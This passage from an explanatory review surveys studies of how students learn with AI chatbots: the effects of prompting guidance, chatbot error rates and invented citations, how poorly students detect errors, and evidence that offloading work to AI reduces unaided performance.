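Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, since both sets of emails raised reported use about equally but only the second raised scores. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the range for the first set, about -0.17 to +0.28 SD, includes a gain as large as the one from the second. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, which gave them more reason to act on an email. Doing practice questions is good advice even for students who don't use a chatbot.

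A larger study, *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), found no benefit among the 572 students in the Nottingham Esperanto experiment. Students spent 15 minutes on a written lesson and about 20 minutes on practice questions, then took a test without notes or AI. During the practice, some could browse the web but not use AI, some had ChatGPT, and some had ChatGPT with written guidance.

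The guidance told students to get examples and ask follow-up questions rather than simply look for answers. In *AI in the Classroom*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2024) had predicted in a preregistered plan that students with guidance would do better than the web group and that students with unguided ChatGPT would do worse. Neither prediction came true. Students with AI had about the same test scores as the web group, although they attempted fewer practice questions.

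Women with high grades seemed to benefit most from the guidance, while the effects on men and on students with lower grades were weaker and sometimes negative. The researchers had predicted the result for women with high grades, which makes it more credible. But they had also registered several other predictions about subgroups, and dividing 572 students by treatment, sex and grades leaves fairly small groups.

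*One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes a semester in which the economist Christian Rojas taught two sections of the same antitrust course there. He encouraged the 29 students in one section to use tools such as ChatGPT, gave them structured guidance and required them to disclose their use. The 28 students in the other section could not use AI but got comparable study support. The AI section took part more in classroom activities and rated the course higher, but the two sections' scores on paper exams taken without AI did not measurably differ. The study was not a randomized trial, as Rojas chose the afternoon section to use AI because afternoon classes usually do slightly worse.

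### Why did guidance help in some studies and not in others?

| Study | Guidance | Did students have to follow it? | Compared with | Unassisted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Five fixed prompts per topic | Yes | Same chatbot, used freely | +0.78 SD |
| Gallegos | Three emails with advice and ready-made prompts | No | Same assistant, no emails | +0.22 SD |
| Franco and colleagues | Written advice for about 20 minutes of practice | No | Web browsing | No detectable gain |
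| UMass Amherst | A semester of structured guidance | Only the disclosure rules | Class without AI | No detectable gain |

Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise estimates. The UMass study had fewer than thirty students in each class, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than about half an SD and would probably have missed a gain like the one in Chile. The Nottingham experiment had roughly 190 students per group and could have missed a gain of somewhat under 0.2 SD. Its result is therefore consistent with a gain in the lower half of the Chilean range, but not with one close to the gain in Michigan.

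The content of the guidance probably explains more. Students in Michigan got finished questions, and students in Chile got some ready-made prompts. The Nottingham students were told how to behave, but they still had to think of good follow-up questions about a language they had first encountered fifteen minutes earlier. They followed the advice to some extent. Contractor and Reyes note that it led them to paste fewer practice questions into ChatGPT, but it didn't raise their scores.

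These students may also have had too little time. In a 20-minute practice period, every follow-up question takes time away from the exercises. They also had some reason to hurry, because they could earn £7 for getting at least 20 practice questions right, on top of £1 for each correct test answer. The Chilean students, by contrast, could use their prompts throughout their exam preparation. Learning to use a chatbot well can take months, as it did for secondary students in the Chinese county.

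Requiring students to do something may also work better than advising them to, since students can ignore an email, and those who most need advice may be the least likely to take it. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues in which students using AI also had to take notes, which raised their later scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations.

Teaching students how to prompt makes chatbots easier to use. In *Enhancing AI Literacy Among Higher Education Students*, presented in April 2026, students found prompting less difficult and were more satisfied with the output after seeing a set of guidelines. The Microsoft review describes graduate students who, after in-depth training, wrote professional memos 64.5% faster with AI and improved their grade from B+ to A. In both cases, though, the gains were in work students did with AI's help.

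Xiao and colleagues also looked for an effect on learning. They randomly assigned their programming students to one of four kinds of instruction and analysed the 431 who completed every stage. The shortest, a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, took about a minute. In the longest, students spent about 37 minutes writing prompts piece by piece with automated feedback. Prompting scores rose by 8 percentage points after the reminder and by 51 after the longest exercise. Six weeks later, on paper and without AI, the gains were still 6 and 24 points.

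The large difference in prompting skill produced no detectable difference in how well students could program. The groups' average final exam scores were between 67% and 71%, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The trial could have missed a difference of a few points, and the instruction came in the eighth week of the course, which left little time for better prompting to affect the exam. The trial also can't show whether instruction is better than none, because every group got some.

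A more detailed prompt doesn't always help students learn more. *StudentBench* (2026) compared short and detailed instructions for AI tutors that helped people study for the mathematics part of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. In a pilot, learners gained 14.3 percentage points with the short instructions and 8.9 with the detailed ones. With newer models the order reversed, and learners using Anthropic's Opus 5 gained 15.3 points with the short version and 18.8 with the detailed one. The later comparison wasn't randomized, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a good prompt for one model may not be the best for the next.

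Getting students to think about the problem may help more than getting them to improve their prompts. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compares two AI tutors for programming students, one that used reflective dialogue and one that helped students refine their prompts. The students with the reflective tutor did worse on the tasks at first, but by the third lab session they were learning more, and the two groups were writing prompts of similar type and quality.

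## How often were the answers wrong, and could students tell?

Even a well-written prompt could get a wrong answer from an early chatbot. The risk depended heavily on the task.

### Error rates in mathematics

To test GPT-4's reliability on the Turkish trial's 57 practice problems, Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each problem. GPT-4 answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time, and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time. Error rates varied widely between problems, so a correct answer to one gave students little evidence that the next would be correct.

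GPT-3.5 made fewer mistakes on textbook algebra, which was probably easier. In *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints*, Pardos and Bhandari (2023) used ChatGPT's December 2022 version to write solutions to 40 problems and rejected 12 (30%). In their larger study, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, they rejected 32% of the solutions to 75 problems, ranging from 25% in elementary algebra to 47% in intermediate algebra. Every rejected solution had wrong steps and a wrong final answer, but none had poor spelling or grammar.

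In the larger study, Pardos and Bhandari removed every problem with a faulty solution before the experiment, so participants saw only correct ones. The participants' 17% learning gain therefore shows the effect of ChatGPT's solutions after a person had checked them. A student working alone would have got a wrong solution about a third of the time.

### Invented references

Students who used a chatbot for essays could also be given references to works that did not exist. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year college writing, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They searched for all 636 works that the papers cited and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's.

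Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a wrong date, page number or other substantive error. Overall, only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors. GPT-4 cost $20 a month at the time, so students who didn't pay got the less reliable model.

Invented references are hard to spot because they often combine real authors with fictitious titles, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). A working link doesn't prove that a reference is real either. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 20% of 176 references on mental health. Most of the invented references came with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, and 64% of those DOIs led to a real but unrelated article. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge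 eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are less familiar subjects. A student who tested the chatbot on a well-known topic would therefore have overestimated its reliability on less familiar ones.

### Checking takes the knowledge that the student is trying to gain

A student can check some answers without knowing how to find them. Suppose the chatbot had answered 2x - 3y - 13 = 0 in the Turkish exercise about parallel lines. The line should pass through (-2, 3), but substituting those values gives -4 - 9 - 13 = -26 instead of 0. A student who knows what an equation of a line means can reject this answer in a few seconds.

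Students can rarely test an explanation this way. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) includes a question about why paper scraps at the bottom of a glass of stirred water collect in the middle. To judge an explanation, a student has to understand how the water moves, which is what the student was asking about.

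In February 2023, Dahlkemper and colleagues tested how well physics students at the University of Göttingen could judge chatbot answers. Their analysis covers 97 students, nearly all in their first or third semester. For each of three questions, the students rated four answers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. The researchers had written the only correct answer, and the three that ChatGPT had written were all wrong, incomplete or misleading.

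The students did well on the easiest question, which most of them had seen as an exercise a few weeks earlier. They rated the correct solution 4.0 out of 5 for scientific accuracy and ChatGPT's answers about 2.1 on average. They rated one faulty answer almost as highly as the correct solution on the question about paper scraps, which required them to apply what they knew to a new problem. The paper's abstract treats these two ratings as equal, but the detailed analysis shows a small, statistically significant lead for the correct solution.

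Students who expected to do well on a question were better at telling good answers from bad ones, but only on the two easier questions. On the hardest, their confidence made almost no difference. Students also tended to rate an answer as more accurate if they thought it was well written, which is a poor guide when a chatbot writes everything well. The task was easier than real study in one important way, because every student saw a correct answer alongside the faulty ones, while a student at home usually has just one answer to judge.

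### What students accepted while solving problems

In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 27 university students with a background in physics half an hour to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on their own. Another 12 students could use Google instead. The researchers had picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly but could give hints on.

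Physicists judged only about 22% of ChatGPT's answers to be correct. This isn't a typical rate because of how the researchers chose the problems, but having so many wrong answers makes the study a good test of whether students notice errors. Students rated 47% of all the answers as good. That included 91% of the correct answers, but they had trouble spotting the wrong ones, which made up more than half of the answers they rated as good.

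The paper also reports a "false-positive rate" of 57%. This fits the other figures if it means the share of approved answers that were wrong, or the share of wrong answers that students approved if neutral ratings are left out. It can't be the share of all wrong answers that students approved, because those approvals plus the approvals of correct answers would exceed the total students gave. Counting neutral ratings, students approved a little over a third of the wrong answers and clearly rejected less than a third.

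Students with ChatGPT scored an average of 1.0 point out of 12, and those with Google scored 1.8. Krupp and colleagues did not assign the groups at random, and most of the Google group took part online, so this difference is weak evidence. The records of what students typed are more informative. ChatGPT users pasted in a whole problem 84 times and followed up on an answer, such as to question a mistake, 36 times. Google users pasted in a whole problem three times, and mostly searched for formulas or parts of the problem. A search engine doesn't return a finished solution to this kind of problem, so its users had to do some of the thinking first.

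Some students could probably have caught errors but didn't try. High-school students know arithmetic much better than the topic they are practising, so if those in the Turkish trial had read GPT-4's solutions carefully, arithmetic slips should have lowered their practice scores less than wrong methods did. Bastani and colleagues found that both lowered scores by about the same amount, though the estimate for arithmetic slips is imprecise. The same analysis implies that plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 36 points on a problem it always solved correctly. On a problem where it always used a wrong method, students would have scored about 9 points lower than those with only textbooks. The researchers conclude that students were either unable to detect the errors or unwilling to spend the effort.

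### Errors planted on purpose

Chatbots tend to make errors on hard problems, so it is difficult to separate the effect of an error from the effect of the problem's difficulty. Li, Song and colleagues avoided this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025) by building a chatbot for introductory statistics and programming it to make specific errors. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus by using a button below each answer to report problems.

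A learner had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their results on practice problems suggest that most missed it. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the related problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

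Practice scores measure how well learners did with help, but Li and colleagues also report that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered learners' confidence in their own ability. The experiment was not fully randomized. The researchers also made each error about the topic learners were practising, so a typical chatbot mistake would probably do less harm.

Learners who knew less about statistics beforehand lost more on the practice problems, as did women. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots reported fewer errors. Interviews help explain why prior knowledge matters. Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, so someone who had no beliefs about the topic, or who already believed the chatbot's mistake, had no reason to check. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests keeping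 such chatbots for later in a course, when students have learned the basics and are preparing for a test.

The Turkish results seem to conflict with this, since GPT-4's wrong methods had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems. The Hechinger Report suggested that the errors may have contributed to the exam loss. The data don't rule this out, but even for a problem that GPT-4 always got wrong, the extra loss on the exam was probably no more than about 11 points. The two studies are compatible if the students used the chatbots differently. Someone who copies a solution without reading it won't pick up its misconception, but someone who relies on the chatbot to explain a new topic may well.

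### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose a student gets 100 answers, half of them wrong, and catches one error in five. The student rejects 10 answers and accepts 90, of which 40 (44%) are wrong. If only 5 of the 100 answers are wrong, the student rejects one and accepts 99, of which 4 (about 4%) are wrong.

If a share *e* of answers is wrong, and the student catches a share *c* of the errors and never rejects a correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is *e*(1 - *c*) / (1 - *ec*).

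| Answers that are wrong | Wrong share accepted if the student catches none | If the student catches 1 in 5 | If the student catches 4 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 32% | 32% | 27% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

Students in the experiments caught about one error in five, which barely helps. A more accurate chatbot helps much more. A student who checks nothing but uses a tool that is wrong 5% of the time accepts wrong answers to 5% of questions. A student who catches four errors in five from a tool that is wrong half the time accepts wrong answers to 10%.

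Checking every answer also takes time. In the larger study by Pardos and Bhandari, someone who already knew the material took about 38 seconds on average to check a mathematics solution. At that speed, checking 100 answers takes just over an hour. A perfect checker would find an error about every two minutes if 32 of the answers were wrong, or about every twelve and a half minutes if 5 were wrong. A beginner who needs three minutes per answer would take five hours to check all 100, which is an hour per error if 5 are wrong.

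### Ways of checking

The most common advice is to compare the answer with a second source. The learners in Li's experiment could use a textbook and a search engine and still missed most errors, so having a source available isn't enough. References are easier to check this way because a student can search a library catalogue for the title and authors without knowing the subject.

Checking a solution against an answer key is quick and takes little knowledge. It would have caught every faulty solution that Pardos and Bhandari rejected, since all of those solutions ended in a wrong answer. But keys exist only for set exercises and usually don't cover explanations.

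Giving a chatbot the answer key helps but doesn't prevent all errors. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam taken by 70 students. Even with the correct answers, the model made an error in 7% of its feedback, or two to three flawed comments per student on average. Many errors were harmless, such as a wrong word or a bad translation. The more serious ones explained a statistical concept incorrectly in a way that students might not notice.

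A student who solves the problem before asking has an answer to compare with the chatbot's. How much this helps depends on how often the student is right. Suppose the chatbot is right half the time, and when it and the student are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer one time in four. If the student is right 60% of the time, an answer they agree on has an 86% chance of being correct. For a beginner who is right only 10% of the time, that falls to 31%, so an answer they agree on is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared mistakes were plausible, because early studies that Dahlkemper and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT's physics errors resembled those of novices.

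Students can also ask the chatbot to check their own solutions. *EduWild* (2026), which examines how chatbots set up by teachers fail in real use, distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The chatbot may confirm a mistake, for example by praising a student who writes that 7 × 8 = 54. Or it may reject a correct answer, such as a valid proof that differs from the reference solution. The second failure can lead a student to abandon something they had understood.

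Students can reduce errors in mathematics by asking the same question in several new chats and comparing the answers. Pardos and Bhandari generated ten solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. This cut the error rate from about a third to between 0 and 2% in the three algebra subjects and to 13% in statistics. Students can compare the ten final answers without knowing the subject.

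The method works because wrong answers often differ from one another while the right one repeats, so it fails when the chatbot keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot always gives either the right answer to a problem or one particular wrong answer. If it is right 70% of the time, the most common answer in ten attempts is right about 90% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the most common answer is right about 10% of the time, and the student will also be more confident in that answer.

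Asking ChatGPT "Is this correct?" is much less useful than starting again. Walters and Wilder cite several studies in which ChatGPT often gave a false reply when users asked whether its references were real.

### How reliable are chatbots in late 2026?

AI models can now solve most school mathematics problems. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists AIME 2025, a difficult American high-school competition, among its legacy tests. Exercises like those in the Turkish trial are much easier, so a leading model today would seldom give a student a wrong answer to them.

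Models still often fail to answer questions about obscure facts correctly. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions from many fields and penalizes wrong guesses. The highest accuracy listed on the firm's *All evaluations* in September 2026 was 67%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Even this model failed to answer about a third of the questions correctly, so it matters a lot whether a model declines to answer instead of guessing.

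Leading models differ in how often they guess wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the test in September, 44 against 43 for Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable gave more correct answers. Because the test deducts points for wrong guesses, Astra must have made fewer of them. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the Google model's gains on the firm's broader index partly to fewer hallucinations, which are false answers presented as fact. By late October another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led AA-Omniscience, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Most students could not use either Gemini model then, because Google had given access only to selected users.

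Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 hard questions correctly. The first guesses on 60% of the remaining 40 and gets those 24 wrong, so 29% of its answers are wrong. The second guesses on only 5% of the remaining 40 and gets those two wrong, about 3% of its answers. The models are equally accurate, but a student would have to check the first one's answers far more carefully. Both would make fewer errors on ordinary coursework, which is easier than this test.

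Chatbots' references have improved less than their mathematics. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that 14% to 95% of their references were invalid, depending on the model. Letting models search the web did not consistently help. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web addresses that systems with web search gave as sources, and found that 3% to 13% had probably never existed, depending on the system. Most of these systems dated from 2024 and 2025.

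Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The tool only checks whether a page exists, so the student still has to read the page to find out whether it supports the claim.

### Do rarer errors make students check less?

There is good reason to expect students to check less as chatbots become more accurate. A student who checks answers soon finds an error if half of them are wrong, and so has a reason to continue. When only 5% are wrong, the beginner in the earlier example spends an hour on each error found, and most students would sensibly give up. Bastani and colleagues compare the problem to autopilot, which the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use less so that they would keep the skills they need when it fails.

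The evidence from students is indirect. In the planted-error experiment, learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, but they may also have differed in other ways. The University of Wollongong describes a law-course chatbot that was too unreliable for many teaching purposes. Only 27% of the students preferred its immediate feedback to waiting a day or more for a human tutor, which suggests that students can become wary of a tool that makes mistakes. Deadlines probably make students less careful, and *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI* notes that pressure to finish quickly may lower the standard of checking. None of these studies varied how often the same chatbot was wrong, as a direct test would require.

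Students will probably accept fewer wrong answers as models improve, even if they also check less. If a student stops checking when the error rate falls from 50% to 5%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong still drops from 44% to 5%. But the student then accepts every remaining error, and those errors are likely to be mostly in unfamiliar topics, where the student is least able to notice them.

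Warnings might help students decide when to check a chatbot's answers. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer, which meant that students couldn't use the warnings to tell which answers to check. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, and the researchers suggest that the warnings need to be more credible. They also tried a chatbot that gave shorter answers. Learners became better at spotting faulty reasoning, though they didn't consult other sources more often.

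## Why can students finish the work and learn little from it?

A chatbot that never made a mistake could still leave a student unprepared for an exam. Teachers set homework so that students practise skills, such as recalling a rule or finding the gap in an argument, and a correct answer from a chatbot lets them finish without that practice. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, using something outside the head to make a task less demanding, as people do with a shopping list or a calculator. Offloading does little harm when the work is incidental, such as the long division in a physics problem, but it is a problem when the student offloads the skill that the exercise is meant to practise.

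Researchers knew long before chatbots that people can do well in practice and learn little. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Soderstrom and Bjork for this distinction between performance and learning, and argues that it is now hard to observe on a large scale. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people can do without AI. Experiments can show this, but only for small groups. They can also test different explanations for why people learn less.

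### Answers without practice

Recalling something, known as retrieval practice, strengthens the memory of it. In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Students who reread it did better on a test five minutes later, but those who had recalled it did better after a week. A chatbot can take away this practice, because a student who would have had to remember how to divide fractions can read the solution instead.

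If this explains the loss, students who get answers from a chatbot should do worse on later tests, and the gap should widen over the following days. The loss should also shrink if students try each problem before asking.

Good evidence supports the first prediction. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 - 1/2) × 5/6. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. Its prompt already contained the correct solution, so they could type "answer?" and get the right answer. After 11 or 12 problems the AI disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

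| Last three problems, without AI | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Difference in SD (95% range) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | -0.45 (-0.69 to -0.22) | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | -0.20 (-0.36 to -0.03) | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | -0.42 (-0.73 to -0.11) | 8% | 1% |

The second trial gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the comparison group but kept similar people in the AI group, because the chatbot could solve the problems for them. In the second trial, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test taken before the practice, and the gap between the groups fell from 17 points to 6.

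Liu and colleagues also argue that AI makes people less persistent. Participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, so skipping a problem probably meant they had given up. The researchers suggest that people get used to instant answers and then find unaided work more tiresome. But even if participants would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping would explain at most about half of the gap in each trial. The rest comes from people who tried and got the answer wrong. In the second trial, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

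These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and had no later test, so they can't show whether the gap widens. Earlier trials that tested students a week later show no sign that it does. The children who had used Codex had not fallen behind by then, and the Middlebury students who were allowed AI were still ahead. But neither trial compared recalling with rereading, and neither required some chatbot users to attempt a problem before asking for help. The evidence that students learn less because they miss practice in general is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn less because they miss retrieval in particular.

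### Fewer mistakes to learn from

People also learn by getting stuck and finding a way out. If AI removes that experience, their learning should suffer most on whatever the AI did for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides some evidence for this from 52 people who already programmed regularly in Python. They had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete, correct code for both.

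The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (approximate 95% range 0.2 to 1.3). The group also wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

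The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding errors in code, and smallest on questions about reading code. The participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, while both groups had plenty of code to read. This fits the explanation, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and 26 people per group is too few to measure the differences precisely. The researchers also told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, which encouraged participants with AI to let it do the work rather than spend extra time understanding the code.

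### Less mental effort

Chatbots can also reduce learning when students are only reading about a topic and have no exercise to outsource. Cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of what people can hold in mind at once, separates the mental effort students spend on distractions such as irrelevant web pages, on the difficulty of the material, and on connecting and making sense of new ideas. The theory predicts that students learn less if a chatbot reduces the last kind of effort.

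*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) tested this with 91 students at a German university in spring 2023. The students were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or Google and had 20 minutes to find out whether a friend should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They then wrote a recommendation without access to their notes or the websites and chats they had used.

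The ChatGPT group reported less effort of all three kinds than the Google group. The biggest difference was in the effort spent making sense of the material, which averaged 3.1 out of 7 in the ChatGPT group and 4.8 in the Google group. The ChatGPT group's recommendations included an average of 1.2 of seven relevant points, compared with 1.9 for the Google group, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

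The result is clear, but it is less clear that effort explains it. Stadler and colleagues report that the difference in sense-making effort statistically accounts for the difference in the recommendations. But one statement they used to measure effort was that it was "difficult to connect the central content", which sounds more like confusion than useful thinking. They also didn't examine what students had read, so ChatGPT's answers may simply have covered fewer of the seven points.

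Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun addressed this second problem in experiments published in 2025. People who learned about a topic from a chatbot's summary later wrote sparser and less original advice than people who used web links, even when both had seen the same core facts. Sparser advice doesn't prove that people knew less, but the result makes it less likely that missing information alone explains the difference.

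Taking notes restores some of the effort. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues analysed results from 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools in 2024. Each pupil studied two short history passages for 10 to 15 minutes each. They used a GPT-3.5 chatbot for one and took notes on the other, either with or without the chatbot. They didn't know they would be tested three days later.

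Pupils who took notes on one passage without the chatbot and studied another with it scored 10.8 out of 20 on facts from the first passage and 8.8 on facts from the second. On questions that required them to connect ideas, they scored 4.9 and 4.0 out of 12. They reported putting more effort into taking notes, as the theory predicts. They also spent slightly longer on it, but time did not predict scores.

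Adding notes to the chatbot produced only a small gain, about a third as large as the gain from notes alone. One possible reason is that pupils had to split the same few minutes between the two activities. They sent about six messages when they also took notes and nine when they didn't. The trial found that taking notes worked better than using the chatbot, but it had no group that only read the passages, so it can't show whether the chatbot harmed learning.

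### What can brain recordings add?

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) tried to observe reduced effort directly. They divided 54 people into three groups, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools over three sessions. EEG electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity. Connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals from different electrodes were related, was weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. The ChatGPT users also had trouble quoting from essays they had finished minutes earlier.

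In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote unaided had weaker brain connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as a sign that "cognitive debt" had built up over the four-month study.

The sample is too small to support that conclusion. Each group had 18 people at the start, and the fourth session had 18 in total. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also object that the researchers allowed for up to 1,000 separate statistical analyses of the brain data without explaining how those analyses were selected.

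Even a reliable difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret because, as Stanković and colleagues point out, it could reflect a change of strategy, shifts in attention or lower motivation. According to the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the analysis covered only connectivity, not signal strength, and EEG cannot precisely locate activity deep in the brain.

The quoting result is easier to understand, but it is weak evidence about learning. People who let ChatGPT write their sentences have less reason to remember the wording, but may still understand the argument. The search-engine group quoted about as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help builds up cognitive debt. The researchers also asked participants about their arguments, which would have measured understanding better, but Stanković and colleagues found no results for that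 question in the paper.

### When can less effort help?

Some kinds of effort don't help students learn. Someone who spends ten minutes closing irrelevant web pages has less time and attention for the subject. If a chatbot does that sorting and the student uses the freed attention to understand the material, the student should learn more. Because of this possibility, Stadler and colleagues predicted only that their two groups would differ, without saying which would do better.

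The Middlebury trial is the best evidence for this view. Contractor and Reyes found that students allowed to use AI spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time writing and 4.4 points more reading and searching. They learned more, and the essays they wrote without AI a week later were 0.24 SD better than the other students'. The researchers explain this with a model in which the benefits of using AI as a tutor outweigh the losses from delegating work to it.

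However, in a study period of about 33 minutes, 4.4 percentage points is only a minute and a half of extra reading and searching. That probably can't explain the whole gain, so the quality of the chatbot's explanations may have mattered more.

Lower effort may also have no effect on what people remember. In *Learning and Engaging With AI* (2026), people searched the web with or without a chatbot and then took a memory test. Their workload and search strategies differed, but their memory scores were similar.

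Students learned more with ChatGPT at Middlebury and less with it in the German sunscreen experiment, though both studies gave them a fixed time to study an unfamiliar topic. It is still unclear why, but any of several differences could have mattered. The Middlebury students could combine the chatbot with an introductory reading and other sources, and they had to use the information in an essay while they studied. The German students had only ChatGPT and wrote nothing until afterwards. The Middlebury students also had a newer model, and they had to choose the correct answers on their test, while the German students had to remember points unprompted.

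The case for lower effort is therefore strongest when students are trying to understand something new, can also read other sources, and have to use what they read. It also helps if the study time is fixed, so that they can't just finish early. The case is weakest when the effort is itself the practice, as with the fraction problems.

### Mistaking a clear explanation for knowledge

While studying, students have to notice what they don't understand and decide what to do about it. Fan and colleagues call leaving this job to AI "metacognitive laziness" (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). They would expect students with a chatbot to plan and check their work less, and so to learn no more even though they hand in better work. *Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026) cites Fan and colleagues among several studies in which AI reduced students' depth of inquiry, use of evidence or management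 of their own studying. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites them for the finding that performance with AI can improve while ability without it stays flat or falls.

Fluent text may add to the problem, because students who easily follow a clear explanation can assume they could now explain the idea themselves. Information Age's *Almost 80pc of Australian uni students now use AI* calls this an "illusion of competence". If it is common, chatbot users should rate their learning higher than their test results justify. Several trials asked participants to rate their learning.

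| Trial | Result without AI | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, plain GPT-4 | Lower than the group without AI | They had learned about as much |
| Germany, Python beginners | No detectable difference | They had learned more than others who had improved equally |
| English schools | Lower than with notes | The chatbot had helped more than notes |
| Developers learning Trio | Lower than the group without AI | They had learned less |
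| Middlebury | Higher than the group without AI | They knew no more |

The first three results fit the prediction, although the English pupils did not rate their performance higher with the chatbot. The developers noticed that they had learned less, possibly because they had more experience of learning new programming tools. The Middlebury students made the opposite mistake when they rated their knowledge. But when Contractor and Reyes later asked them how much AI had changed their scores, their average guess was close to the measured effect. False confidence is therefore a risk, but chatbot users don't always overestimate what they have learned.

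None of these trials shows that fluent writing causes the false confidence. To test that, researchers would have to give students the same information in clear prose and in clumsy prose, then compare students' ratings of their own learning with their scores. Students may also overrate their learning because they finished more exercises or enjoyed the session more.

Misjudging the benefit can still affect how students choose to study. Of the English pupils who tried both the chatbot and ordinary notes, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. A few pupils preferred the chatbot alone to combining it with notes, and their most common reason was that it did the work for them.

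### Is asking for answers to blame?

These explanations all imply that having AI do the work should harm learning more than asking it to explain the material. Comparisons of people who used AI in different ways seem to confirm this, but those people chose how to use it, so they may have differed in other ways too.

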